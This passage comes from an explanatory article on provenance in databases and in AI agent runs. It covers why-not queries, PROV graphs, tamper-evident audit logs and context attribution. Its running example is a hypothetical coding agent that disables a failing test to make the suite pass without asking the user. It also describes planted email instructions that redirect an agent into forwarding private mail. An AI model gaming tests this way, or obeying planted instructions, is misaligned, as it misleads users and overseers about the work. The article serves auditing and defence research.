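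If the user asks why test_dates didn't run in the final suite, the trace leads back to the edit at step 6 and then to the model's request for that edit, where it stops. A Whyline user who reaches a function that the tool didn't record can read the function's code, but the model has no such code to read.

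## Where data came from: why, where and why-not in databases

Database researchers asked the Whyline's two questions about data instead of programs. A database stores rows in tables, and a query is an exact instruction for selecting and combining those rows into a new table, called the answer. A user may want to know which stored rows a surprising row in the answer came from, or why an expected row is missing.

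The answer to either question comes from provenance, a record of which inputs and steps a result came from. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, use the example of a travel website with one table of agencies and another of tours. A query returns the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour. BayTours is in the answer because of three rows:

- x, in the agency table: BayTours, San Francisco, phone 415-1200
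- y, in the tour table: BayTours, Santa Cruz, boat, $250
- z, in the tour table: BayTours, Monterey, boat, $400

The query joins the two tables, pairing each agency with its own tours. It pairs x with y and x with z. Both pairs give the same name and phone number, so the answer lists BayTours once.

### Why, where and how

The simplest kind of provenance is lineage, the set of all rows that contributed to the answer, here {x, y, z}. Lineage doesn't show that BayTours would still be in the answer if it had only one of its two boat tours. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguished two more specific kinds.

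The why-provenance of an answer is a list of witnesses, which are sets of rows that are each enough to produce it. BayTours has two witnesses, {x, y} and {x, z}. The whole database would also be enough, so the definition counts only sets that the query combines. The where-provenance of a value is the cell the query copied it from. The phone number came from the phone cell of row x. None of it was copied from rows y and z, but it would not be in the answer if both were gone, so even in a database a value can depend on more than the cell it was copied from.

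Both kinds of provenance can vary with how a programmer writes the query. The name "BayTours" is in both tables, so the query can copy it from x or from y and z. The two versions return the same answer on any database, but the where-provenance of the name differs. A redundant step can also add a witness that contains unnecessary rows, but it doesn't change the minimal witnesses, which contain none.

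How-provenance also records how the query combined the rows. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, write it as a polynomial, multiplying rows that the query uses together and adding alternatives. For BayTours this gives

xy + xz.

A join multiplies the annotations of the rows it combines. A union, which merges two tables, adds the annotations of identical rows. A projection also adds them when it drops columns and merges any rows that have become identical.

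A polynomial can contain more information than a list of witnesses or a lineage. In one of Green and colleagues' examples, two answers have the same lineage, {r, s}, but their polynomials are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. The query can derive the first answer in three ways: two use r twice, and one uses r and s. If a user stops trusting s, the first answer still has support from r alone, but the second has no trusted support.

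Researchers use different names for these ideas. Green and colleagues use "why-provenance" for what others call lineage, and the University of Washington's *Lecture 18* (2012) warns that the literature's terminology is inconsistent.

### Working out the effect of a deletion

To find out what would happen if someone deleted a row, a user can replace its symbol with 0:

| Deleted | xy + xz becomes | Is BayTours still in the answer? |
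|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | No |
| y | xz | Yes |
| z | xy | Yes |
| y and z | 0 | No |

Green and colleagues proved that this works, without running the query again, for every query that uses only selection, projection, join and union. The same polynomial can also be used to count duplicates. If the tour table contained three copies of y, and the query kept duplicates, BayTours would be in the answer 1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 4 times. A user can substitute any values that can be added and multiplied under the usual rules, including true and false. Mathematicians call such a system, which doesn't need subtraction, a commutative semiring.

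The method has trouble with negation, where a query requires that some row *not* exist, because its polynomials only have symbols for existing rows.

### Why an answer is missing

*PUG* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2018) describes a tool that handles such queries and illustrates it with a table of five trains. Trains run from New York to Washington and Chicago, from Washington and Chicago to Seattle, and from Seattle to Chicago. The query returns pairs of cities where a traveler can get from the first to the second with exactly one change, but not directly.

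The pair New York to Seattle is in the answer. Its explanation contains two derivations, one through Washington and one through Chicago, and the absence of a direct train. Adding a direct train to the table would remove the pair from the answer.

Seattle to New York is not in the answer. To explain why not, the tool lists every derivation that could have produced the pair and identifies where each one failed:

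| Change at | Train from Seattle to there? | Train from there to New York? |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Yes | **No** |
| Washington | **No** | **No** |
| Seattle | **No** | **No** |
| New York | **No** | **No** |

The query's other condition, that there is no direct train, holds in all four cases, so the explanation leaves it out. The Chicago derivation is the closest to succeeding, since one new train would complete it.

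*First-Order Provenance Games* (Köhler, Ludäscher and Zinn, 2013) showed that one method can answer both why and why-not questions. It treats a query as a game in which one player claims that a row is in the answer and the other disputes it. If the row is missing, the reason the first player can't win explains its absence. For queries without negation, the game yields the same information as provenance polynomials.

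Two of the four derivations are unrealistic, because nobody leaving Seattle changes trains in Seattle. The tool includes them because it tries every city in the table. Lee, Köhler and colleagues (2016), in *Efficiently Computing Provenance Graphs for Queries with Negation*, note that the list of derivations would be infinite if unknown cities could exist, so they allow only values that are in the database or the query. If the table also had a column of prices, the tool might still try a price as the place to change trains, so users can specify which values make sense in each column.

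### Missing data or a step that discarded it

A why-not answer can identify missing data, such as a train from Chicago to New York, or the query step that discarded data that might have led to the expected answer. Lee and colleagues credit Chapman and Jagadish's *Why not?* (2009) with first posing the problem in terms of query steps.

*Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2020) shows the difference with an example. An Airbnb customer complains that no shared rooms were available in Seattle's Queen Anne area on November 9, 2016. An analyst writes a query that selects listings in Queen Anne and joins them with a table of available dates. The result contains no shared rooms, so the customer was right.

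A small sample of the data has six listings, three of them with shared rooms. Two of the three are in Queen Anne but have no entry for that date, and the third, Seattle Couch, is downtown. An answer about the data would be that the table of dates lacks entries for the two Queen Anne rooms. An answer about the query would be that the join discarded those rooms and the filter on area discarded Seattle Couch.

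The answer about data is more useful if the analyst suspects that hosts forgot to enter dates, and the answer about the query is more useful if the analyst may have typed the wrong area. But an answer that names only one step of the query can be misleading. Seattle Couch was available only on November 10, so the date requirement would still exclude it even if the analyst removed the area filter.

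Finding data to add can also be difficult. Comer and Tannen show in *The Complexity of Finding Missing Answer Repairs* that if the query is not fixed in advance, deciding whether any suitable change to the database exists is about as hard as deciding whether a query can ever return anything.

### Thousands of failed derivations

A complete list of failures grows very quickly. To explain why there are no shared rooms, a tool has to try every combination of a listing's name, ID, property type, neighborhood and price. The sample contains 6 names, 6 IDs, 3 property types, 5 neighborhoods and 4 prices, which makes

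6 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 2,160

failed derivations for one question about six listings. For the full data the number is about 15 trillion. Many of the combinations are meaningless, since they pair one listing's name with another listing's ID.

Some tools avoid the problem by returning a single failed derivation, for example that the listing Central Place was not available for $130. Lee and colleagues doubt that the analyst's manager would accept this as an explanation, even though it is true. The answer is empty only because every derivation failed, and this one failure doesn't rule out that Central Place was available at another price or that another listing had a shared room.

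They instead summarize the failures as patterns, which fix some values and leave placeholders for the others. One pattern in the example fixes the room type as shared and the property type as apartment, leaves the name, ID, neighborhood and price open, and records that the listing exists but the entry for the date doesn't. This means that no shared room in a Queen Anne apartment was available that day at any price. The tool also reports how much of the complete list each pattern covers.

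A pattern made entirely of placeholders would cover every failure without explaining any of them. The tool therefore scores patterns on how many failures they cover and how many specific values they add to those in the question, and returns a limited number of them. Instead of first building the complete list, it generates derivations at random, nearly all of which fail, and discards the few that succeed. This sampling makes the method fast enough for large databases, but the coverage figures are estimates.

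### From provenance to dependence and responsibility

Cheney, Ahmed and Acar (2007), in *Provenance as Dependency Analysis*, connect provenance formally to program slicing. They define part of an output as depending on part of an input if changing that part of the input may change that part of the output. In their example, a query averages the molecular weights of the proteins in each chemical reaction, and one average comes out negative, which is impossible. The data slice for that average contains the weights that were averaged, one of which was wrongly entered as −700, and the IDs that determined which proteins to include. It leaves out the proteins' names because changing a name could not affect the average.

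To make this exact, they attach a label to each part of the input and define how a query carries labels over to its output. The labels are dependency-correct if, for any label c, changing only the input parts labeled c can change only the output parts labeled c. The labels on part of an output then identify its backward slice, the parts of the input it may depend on.

This condition covers the dependence that the dynamic slice of the test-status program missed. If the labels are dependency-correct, the status "pass" must also carry the label of the number of failing tests.

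A tool could satisfy the condition by putting every label on every part of the output, but the result would be useless. A slice through a language model comes close to this because it includes nearly all of the context. Fewer labels are more informative, but Cheney and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always find the smallest correct set. Practical tools therefore use approximations that may include too much but never leave out a real dependence.

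Even a good slice can be long, and it doesn't rank its contents. In *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010) rank rows by adapting Halpern's degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other rows that must be deleted before deleting this one removes the answer. In the travel example, x has a responsibility of 1, because deleting it alone removes BayTours. Rows y and z each have a responsibility of 1/2, because deleting either one removes BayTours only if the other has already been deleted.

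Their example is a query for the genres of all films by directors named Burton. A user thinking of Tim Burton, who is known for dark fantasies, might be surprised to see "Music" and "Musical" in the answer. The lineage of these two genres contains 137 rows, too many to read comfortably. For "Musical", the film *Sweeney Todd* and the directors Tim, David and Humphrey Burton share the highest responsibility, 1/3. Humphrey Burton's films are at the bottom with 1/5 each. The ranking therefore shows that Tim Burton did make a musical and that the query was ambiguous.

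For a missing answer, Meliou and colleagues count rows to add instead of rows to delete, and somebody has to supply the candidate rows. In the train example, a train from Chicago to New York would have a responsibility of 1. A train from Seattle to Washington would have a responsibility of 1/2, because a train from Washington to New York would also have to be added.

For queries that only select, project and join, a computer can efficiently find all the causes of an answer. Calculating each cause's exact responsibility is NP-hard for some of these queries, so no known algorithm is efficient in every case.

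### Why a language model has no such polynomial

These methods work because the query is available and its operations have fixed meanings. The query's text determines that BayTours needs x and either y or z, so it also determines what each deletion would do. Deleting y also doesn't change what z means.

Suppose d stands for the user's demand for a passing test suite in the coding run, and n for the project's note that test_dates may be skipped. The polynomial for the agent's action would be dn if it needed both to disable the test, or d + n if either was enough. Deleting the note sets n to 0, so the agent would leave the test alone under dn, which becomes 0, but still disable it under d + n, which becomes d. The log could be the same in both cases, and the model contains no query text that would show which polynomial is right. To find out, an investigator has to rerun the model without the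 note, but deleting it may also change how the model processes the rest of the context.

Where-provenance carries over more easily, because the harness copies text exactly and can record that the note in the agent's context came from a particular file. But this trail ends at compaction, where the model may reword the note. The user's question about why the agent didn't ask first is even harder to answer, because a tool has no list of conditions for asking that it could check to find which one failed.

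## Recording an agent's run as a provenance graph

A database query shows how its result was computed from the data. A language model has no such query, but its harness can log every text that enters or leaves it. A provenance graph organizes that log into steps and artifacts (files, messages, tool outputs) and connects them with typed links.

### The PROV standard

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a widely used vocabulary for such graphs, *PROV-DM* (2013). It has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organization or software. In a PROV graph of the coding run, the user would be an agent too, and a link would record that the coding agent acted on the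 user's behalf.

The main links are "used" (from an activity to an entity), "was generated by" (from an entity to an activity) and "was derived from" (from one entity to another). They all point back in time. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger, Betty, who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She learns from the record that one step grouped a government dataset by region, that another drew the chart from the grouped data, and that Derek, who works for Chart Generators Inc, was involved in both. She then knows where the error could have come in and whom to ask.

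An activity can use one entity and generate another without the second deriving from the first. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint and generated the picture, but the picture does not derive from the paint. For the second entity to derive from the first, the first must have influenced it, and the standard lets whoever writes the record decide whether it did.

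The coding run has these links:

| Step | Activity | Used | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Read a file | Project's notes | Note's text in the context |
| 3 | Run the suite | Code, tests | Report that test_dates failed |
| 4 | Compaction | User's request, note's text, failure report | Summary |
| 5 | Model call | Summary | Remark that test_dates is outdated |
| 6 | Model call | Summary, remark | Command to disable test_dates |
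| 6 | Edit a file | Command, old test file | New test file |
| 6 | Run the suite | Code, new test file | Report that the suite passed |
| 7 | Model call | User's question, context | Answer to the user |

An investigator can start from the new test file and follow the links back through the command and the summary to the note. The links also lead to the user's request, because compaction used the request too. But the instruction to ask before editing tests never reached the summary, so it is like the unused paint. If the graph treats the whole request as one entity, it will seem that the agent still had the instruction at step 6. The harness can avoid this by storing the instruction and the demand for a passing suite as separate entities, and linking only the demand to the summary by derivation.

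### Nine relations and where each link comes from

PROV has no link for whether the note justified disabling the test, and "used" does not mean that the agent would have acted differently without the note. In their survey of agent provenance, Wang and colleagues therefore extend PROV to nine relations in four families:

| Family | Relation | Meaning | Example from the coding run |
|---|---|---|---|
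| Support | Support | One text gives good grounds for a claim or step | The note supports skipping test_dates |
| | Contradict | Two texts cannot both be true | A specification that requires the tested behavior would contradict "outdated" |
| | Invalidate | Later evidence of at least equal authority makes a claim unusable | A correction from the user would invalidate "outdated" |
| Derivation | Derive | One text is a transformation of another | The summary derives from the note |
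| Causal dependence | Trigger | Without this, the step would not have happened | The length of the context triggered compaction |
| | Depend-on | Without this, the step would have gone differently | Without "may be skipped", the agent might have deleted the test instead of disabling it |
| Procedure | Use | The harness supplied this to the step | Step 6 used the summary |
| | Generate | The step produced this | Compaction generated the summary |
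| | Update | A new version replaces an old one in the same place | The new test file updates the old one |

Each family of links needs a different kind of evidence. Annotators can judge support by comparing two texts, without knowing anything about the run, as long as they have agreed on what counts as good grounds. To establish derivation, an investigator has to show that one text was made by transforming the other. Establishing causal dependence usually requires rerunning the agent with something changed, and procedural links come almost entirely from the harness's log.

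Wang and colleagues considered including "came after" among the nine relations but rejected it, because timestamps already give the order of events and neighboring steps may be unrelated. For example, the agent called test_dates outdated just before disabling it. That remark may have prompted the edit, or the agent may have been about to disable the test anyway. The absence of a causal link between the two in the graph means only that nobody has established one.

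Wang and colleagues also label each link with its origin. An instrumented link comes directly from the harness. An inferred link comes from a later judgment by a person or a model, or from an experiment. A declared link comes from the agent's assertion. Use and Generate links are always instrumented. Depend-on links are always inferred, because logs don't record what would have happened in a different run. A Trigger link can be instrumented or inferred. The harness starts compaction when the context reaches a set length, so it can log that trigger. But the model chose to disable the test, so an investigator has to infer what triggered that choice.

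A link taken from an agent's rationale is only declared. The agent's answer at step 7 is evidence that it gave a certain reason, and the graph should not present that reason as something the harness observed. Declared links are the weakest kind, but comparing them with inferred links can be useful. An agent may cite a source that does not support its claim, or leave out one that supports what it did, as the coding agent left out the note.

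These labels also affect what is worth recording. Logging every token instead of every step adds detail but cannot produce Depend-on or Support links. Wang and colleagues advise developers to log each step and put their remaining resources into a way to replay runs and clear rules for annotators.

### Three working systems

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover prompts, responses and calls to a model. Each call is recorded as an activity that used a prompt and a particular model, including settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Links connect the call to the response it generated and the tool execution it informed. To capture this, a programmer adds a one-line marker to each tool's code and wraps the model in a layer that records its inputs and outputs as the agent works.

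Souza and colleagues use the example of a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of possible control decisions, an analysis program scores them, and an agent using GPT-4o picks one. The agent also considers its earlier decisions, so a mistake on layer 2 could affect every layer above it. If a decision looks wrong, a researcher can retrieve the prompt and response behind it, then trace the decision back to the sensor data and forward to later decisions. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so they demonstrated the queries on an imitation of the workflow. They did not measure how accurate or useful the answers were.

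The query results also need careful reading. One example query for the reasoning behind a decision retrieves the model's response, which gives only the model's stated reason. The forward trace from a mistake follows "used" and "generated" links, so it finds every later decision the mistake could have affected, including any that would have been the same without it.

PROV-AGENT has to be in place before the run starts. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, rebuild the graph afterwards from an ordinary log. Their system collects identifying strings, such as file names and web addresses, from each tool's output and looks for them in later tool calls. It links entity e_j to a later call a_i if

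K(e_j) ∩ refs(a_i) ≠ ∅ and j < i,

where K(e_j) is the set of strings that identify the entity and refs(a_i) is the set of references in the call's arguments. Weaker matches, such as shared search terms or column names, become candidate links. A language model then proposes corrections to the graph, and the system rejects any that refer to missing nodes or violate the order of events. Exact links, candidates and the model's edits remain distinguishable, so a reviewer can see which parts of the graph are guesses.

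Matching strings would reveal little about what prompted the edit in the coding run, because the name test_dates is in both the note and the failure report and would link the edit to both. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a string such as a file path creates a link only if it occurs in exactly one tool output. Even then, the paper describes the link as reuse of a value rather than demonstrated causal dependency, so a reviewer may want to check the underlying text. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a tracer that runs beside an unmodified agent and lets the reviewer follow links from a conclusion back to the source records.

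AgentTrails can also combine several runs into one graph. It groups similar steps by comparing their tools, inputs, outputs and positions in the graph, then shows which steps the runs share and where they diverge. Wu and colleagues used this to compare the three highest-scoring runs of an agent that analyzes gene data. The best run went fairly directly from two cancer datasets to the final analysis, while the other two took detours. An engineer might try removing the detours, though the comparison does not show that they caused the lower scores. Wu and colleagues have not yet tested the system on very long runs.

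*Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems* (Aryan and Ekaputra, 2026) comes closest to the Whyline's menu of questions. Its coding agent follows an explicit flowchart in which it runs the tests, analyzes errors, applies a fix and then retries or finishes. SPEAR, the engine that executes the flowchart, stores each action in a PROV-based graph with its tool, status and any files involved. A developer can query the graph with fixed templates for "why", "why-not" and "impact" questions.

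The "why" query returns a chronology of the run that links each action to its tool, status, time and files. SPEAR orders the actions by linking each one to the one before it with PROV's "was informed by" relation. Aryan and Ekaputra call the result a causal chain, but these links amount to the "came after" relation that Wang and colleagues rejected. PROV defines "was informed by" as a relation in which one activity used something the other generated. SPEAR's chronology includes all steps, even those that could not have affected the result, which the Whyline's answers leave out.

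The "why-not" query lists actions that a policy blocked, along with the recorded reason. In one example, the policy blocked a shell command and SPEAR stored "policy: no network commands". If no policy blocked anything, the query returns nothing. It would not help explain why the coding agent didn't ask the user first, because no policy stopped it from asking.

The "impact" query finds later actions that used the same file. In the coding run, it would link the edited test file to the final run of the suite, so a reviewer could see a reason to check the passing result before trusting it. SPEAR cannot yet answer "what if" questions, but it can suggest which actions to replay.

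Aryan and Ekaputra evaluated SPEAR on one scenario, in which the agent repairs failing tests in a small Python project. They ran it five times with each of three retry settings, and all 15 runs succeeded. The runs were deterministic, unlike those of most agents. The median query time was about 13 milliseconds for "why" and "impact" and 31 for "why-not". The queries are therefore fast on small graphs, but nobody has yet tested whether the answers are accurate or help developers. Aryan and Ekaputra plan to compare the answers with labeled runs and to run a user study comparing SPEAR with plain text logs.

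### Memory, compaction and sub-agents

Suppose the coding agent saves "test_dates is outdated" to its memory, and a month later another session reads the note and deletes the test. A graph of the second session would begin with the note, which would look like an established fact. Only a graph that covers both sessions would show that the note came from the unsupported remark at step 5.

Wang and colleagues recommend storing each memory's source, time, author and history from the moment the agent writes it. Without this record, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, an auditor has only the memory's current contents and can't reconstruct the other details. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that signs each memory and keeps a graph showing which memories a model derived from others. The signatures are exact, but the links are inferred because an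 algorithm estimates their strength.

When agents merge and rewrite their memories, they may keep a claim but drop the restrictions on its use that came with its source. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Labeling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

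Compaction creates a different problem for the graph. If the summary is a single node, every later step links back through it to everything the agent had seen before. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a method that could make these links more precise. It splits the summary into entries, has a model judge whether each one contains information from tool outputs or the previous summary, and removes those that don't. But the method checks only what the summary contains, so it would miss the problem in the coding run, where the summary left out an instruction.

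An investigator can find a missing instruction only by comparing the summary with the text it replaced. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect a summary's errors from the compacted context alone, so the harness has to keep the original. In tests by Salle and colleagues, saving the full earlier context to a file did not consistently improve the agents' work, but such a file would still help an investigator.

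A better approach is to prevent the loss. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that compaction kept only 17% of users' constraints on average in one set of tests, while extracting the constraints separately and pinning them in the context preserved most. If the harness pins the user's exact words, it can also log where they came from, so nobody has to infer a link.

Sub-agents add more contexts to the graph. PROV can record that a sub-agent acted on behalf of a lead agent, in which case the lead agent keeps some responsibility for the outcome. The harness can log the message the sub-agent sends back, but unless it also records the sub-agent's run, an investigator can't tell what the message was based on. Even a complete record can't show that the outcome would have been different without the message, so Wang and colleagues treat any claim that a particular sub-agent was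 responsible as an inference.

These logs may omit some effects of an agent's actions. When an agent runs a script, the harness records the command and the text that the script prints, but the script may also delete files or send data to another computer without printing anything. These effects appear in the graph only if the operating system or the other computer records them and someone adds those records to the graph.

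### Can an overseer trust the record?

Developers who debug their own agents have little reason to distrust the logs, but an outside auditor may be relying on a log that the company under investigation produced and could have changed. Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels of assurance: logged, tamper-evident and attested. The auditor has to trust whoever keeps a logged trace. A tamper-evident trace reveals later changes, and an attested trace comes with a guarantee that another party can check. Wang and colleagues found no evidence of tamper-evident or attested traces in the descriptions of the main systems they compared.

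A hash chain is the usual way to make a log tamper-evident. Each entry includes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. But *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system with such a log, explains that someone who controls the whole log can rewrite it from any point and recompute the hashes. They can also cut off the end, because the start of a valid chain is still a valid chain. To detect this, an auditor needs the latest hash and the number of entries from a source that the log's owner does not control.

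Newer systems use outside parties for this purpose. In *NovaFabric* (2026), independent witnesses sign each checkpoint of the log, which makes it harder for an operator to show different versions to different auditors. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors its records on a blockchain. The paper notes that Amazon's cloud logging service requires users to trust Amazon, which doesn't help if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

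A log can also be unaltered but incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. Because a log may omit actions, it is easier to prove that an agent broke a rule than that it didn't. An auditor can prove a violation with one authenticated action and a complete list of what the agent was permitted to do. To rule one out, the auditor needs independent records that would have captured any forbidden action.

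Traces can contain passwords and confidential documents, and redacting this material may remove what an auditor needs to check. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to sign the graph's structure, meaning its nodes, links and order. An auditor could then detect deletions without seeing the contents.

### Measuring whether a graph is right

Even a complete, unaltered log can lead to a wrong graph, because people and models can infer links incorrectly. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalog of 25 entries that covers the whole provenance chain, from evidence and tool outputs through memory and intermediate claims to the final answer, outside effects and recovery. The benchmarks that come closest provide correct answers for only one kind of link. For example, citation benchmarks label which sources support a claim, and failure-tracing benchmarks label which step caused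 the failure. The catalog is not exhaustive, and nobody outside the team checked its ratings.

To fill this gap, researchers need replayable runs in which people have labeled the dependencies, not more tasks of the same kind. Wu and colleagues have started by labeling 234 dependencies in 10 runs by hand. They call their early results promising but have not yet reported how accurately AgentTrails recovers these dependencies.

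Even careful annotators may disagree about the correct graph. In the coding run, one might attribute the edit to the failed test and another to the user's demand for a passing suite. Scoring a system against a single official graph would therefore partly measure its agreement with one annotator. Wang and colleagues suggest accepting any of several defensible graphs, or giving less weight to links the annotators disagree on.

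## Which part of the context the action depended on

The provenance graph of the coding run shows that a summary and the agent's own remark were in the context when the agent disabled test_dates, but it can't show which parts of them affected that action. Each model call takes its whole context as input, so a slice that must not miss anything has to include all of it, even the harness's list of tools. In a real run that may be 100,000 tokens, and an overseer who asks why the agent acted learns nothing from being given all of them.

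### Everything as a possible cause

Investigators of computer break-ins had the same difficulty before language-model agents existed. They work backwards through an operating system's log of what each program read and wrote. A long-running program receives many inputs, and each output may depend on every earlier input, a problem Lee, Zhang and Xu call dependence explosion in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*. If a browser visits ten websites before saving a malicious file, the log links the file to all ten.

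The usual remedy is to split the program's run into smaller units and link each output only to the inputs of its own unit. *HADES* (2024), for example, splits activity by logon session. Each model call in an agent's run is already a separate unit, but a single call reads the whole context, so its output is still linked to everything in that context.

Information-flow control is a security technique that attaches labels such as "untrusted" or "confidential" to data and passes them on to whatever a program makes from that data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a system called Fides. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize some emails and send the summary to a manager, and one email from outside contains a planted instruction to forward private mail to a stranger. Fides labels the outside email as untrusted. While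 that email is in the context, Fides blocks the agent from taking consequential actions, such as sending mail to an external address. With suitable policies, Fides stopped every such attack in a standard benchmark.

This caution makes labels spread too far. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), passing labels through a language model is still an open problem, and for now a tool can only give the output the labels of every input. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, note that a rule against going from an untrusted web page to a written report would also flag ordinary research, in which nothing harmful passes from the page to the report.

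Cai and colleagues' own tool, NeuroTaint, looks for more specific evidence by checking whether the meaning of the untrusted text reappears in the action. If it doesn't, the tool replaces the text with something neutral and assesses whether the agent would still have acted. This second check is needed because planted text can change which tool an agent calls without being copied into the call. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 out of 1 for accuracy in finding flows from untrusted text to actions, against 0.522 for Fides. However, Cai and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for.

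Assuming that every part of the context matters may be more accurate than it sounds. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined places where ordinary open-source programs call a language model and fill slots in a prompt with data. Only 12–14% of these inputs had no visible effect on the output. But a programmer had chosen each input for the task, whereas an agent's context fills up with whatever its tools return, so the share of irrelevant text is probably higher in an agent's context.

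### What a complete log can rule out

Fides can keep labels narrow by storing a tool's result in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the result to another tool without reading it, so the content could not have influenced the choice of tool.

A complete log is much more useful for ruling out explanations of an action than for confirming them. If the harness recorded the exact context of a model call and a text is missing from it, the model did not have that text when it chose its action. If the text is there, the log does not show whether it affected the action.

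The log of the coding run shows that the instruction to ask first was no longer in the agent's context at step 6. The agent therefore can't have read it at that step and decided to ignore it, which is the explanation a user might find most worrying. The log can't show that the agent would have asked if the instruction had still been in its context.

This reasoning requires an exact record of the context, which users don't always have. Text missing from the context can also affect the action indirectly. The model call that wrote the summary had the user's instruction in its context, and the instruction may have affected what the summary contained.

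Looking inside the model doesn't remove the asymmetry. Most language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Each head divides a total weight of 1 among the positions it can read. Xu and colleagues prove that when position s changes slightly, the effect on a head's output at a later position t is at most

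a_ts × c_ts

per unit of change, where a_ts is the weight that the head gives to s when working on t, and c_ts depends on the model's parameters and the text. If the weight is zero in every head on every route from s to the output, a small change at s has no effect. This is the internal equivalent of a text that was missing from the context.

In practice the weights are almost never zero, because attention draws at least slightly on everything in the context. Xu and colleagues also prove that a head can give a text nearly all of its weight without that text affecting the output. Conversely, in one constructed example, a head gives an input a weight of about two billionths, yet replacing that input reverses the model's answer. Even a complete record of the model's arithmetic would therefore not show directly which parts of the context mattered.

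An action also depends on things that were never in the context. Training may have given the model a tendency to get tests passing by the shortest route, which no log of the run would show. In the invented experiment described earlier, the agent disabled test_dates in 80 of 100 attempts, and in 35 of 100 after the note's content was removed. Those 35 could be due to the user's demand for a passing suite, to training or to both. An investigator can rerun the attempts without the user's demand, but can't remove the effects of training this way.

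### Scoring the parts of a context

A log doesn't show which parts of the context mattered, so researchers change the context and measure how the output changes. Context attribution methods score each part of a context by how much it contributed to an output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which finds the parts that led the model to write something, from corroborative attribution, which finds the parts that support what it wrote. The two can give different results when a model misreads its sources. For example, nothing in the coding agent's context supports its remark that test_dates is outdated, so a corroborative method should return nothing, but a contributive method might return the note if the agent had misread "flaky" as "outdated".

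The simplest contributive method is leave-one-out, which removes one part at a time:

score(s) = log p(action | context) − log p(action | context without s)

This method applies the earlier necessity test to each part of the context in turn, using log probabilities. It needs a separate model call for each part, which takes a lot of compute when the context is long.

ContextCite instead removes many parts at once, at random:

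1. Divide the context into d parts, usually sentences.
2. For each trial, keep or remove every part with equal chance, and calculate the probability p that the model would produce the original output.
3. Convert p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability must stay between 0 and 1, but a logit can take any value, so it suits a formula that adds up contributions.
4. Find the weights w that best fit the trials in the formula logit ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, where v_i is 1 if part i was kept and 0 if it was removed.

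Each part's weight is its score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes large weights and so sets most of them to zero. This is reasonable because, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains, a model often relies on only a few parts of its context for a given output. The procedure can therefore work with fewer trials than there are parts. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the answer. In their tests on two small models, ContextCite with 32 trials matched or outperformed leave-one-out and the other methods they tried. When they planted malicious instructions in a context, ContextCite ranked those instructions first more than 95% of the time.

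Random removal also helps when either of two parts is enough to produce the action. Suppose the logit for disabling test_dates is 2 when the context includes the note, the user's demand or both, and −2 when it includes neither. Leave-one-out gives each part a score of zero, because the other is still there. In ContextCite's trials, the demand is missing half the time. Removing the note lowers the logit by 4 in those trials and by nothing in the rest, so the note's weight is about 2. The demand's weight is the same.

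Now suppose the agent needs both the demand and the note. Removing the note lowers the logit by 4 when the demand is present and has no effect when it is absent, so the weight is again about 2. ContextCite's scores therefore can't be used to tell whether either one is enough or both are needed, which a provenance polynomial would write as d + n and dn. The results of the individual trials do differ between the two cases, so an investigator should look at those as well as the scores.

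Other methods reduce the number of model calls. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out by scoring groups of sentences before single ones, using a smaller model as a proxy, or using the proxy to discard unpromising parts first. Smaller proxies match the original model's scores less closely.

A piece of text's influence can also be measured without removing it. *GIF* (2026) measures how much the model's output probabilities shift when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. Xu and colleagues show that this kind of sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident, even if the text decided the output. A slight change can't move a model from 99.9% certainty, though replacing the text might reverse its answer. Such confidence is common. The open model Qwen3-8B gave one in five of its outputs a probability above 99%.

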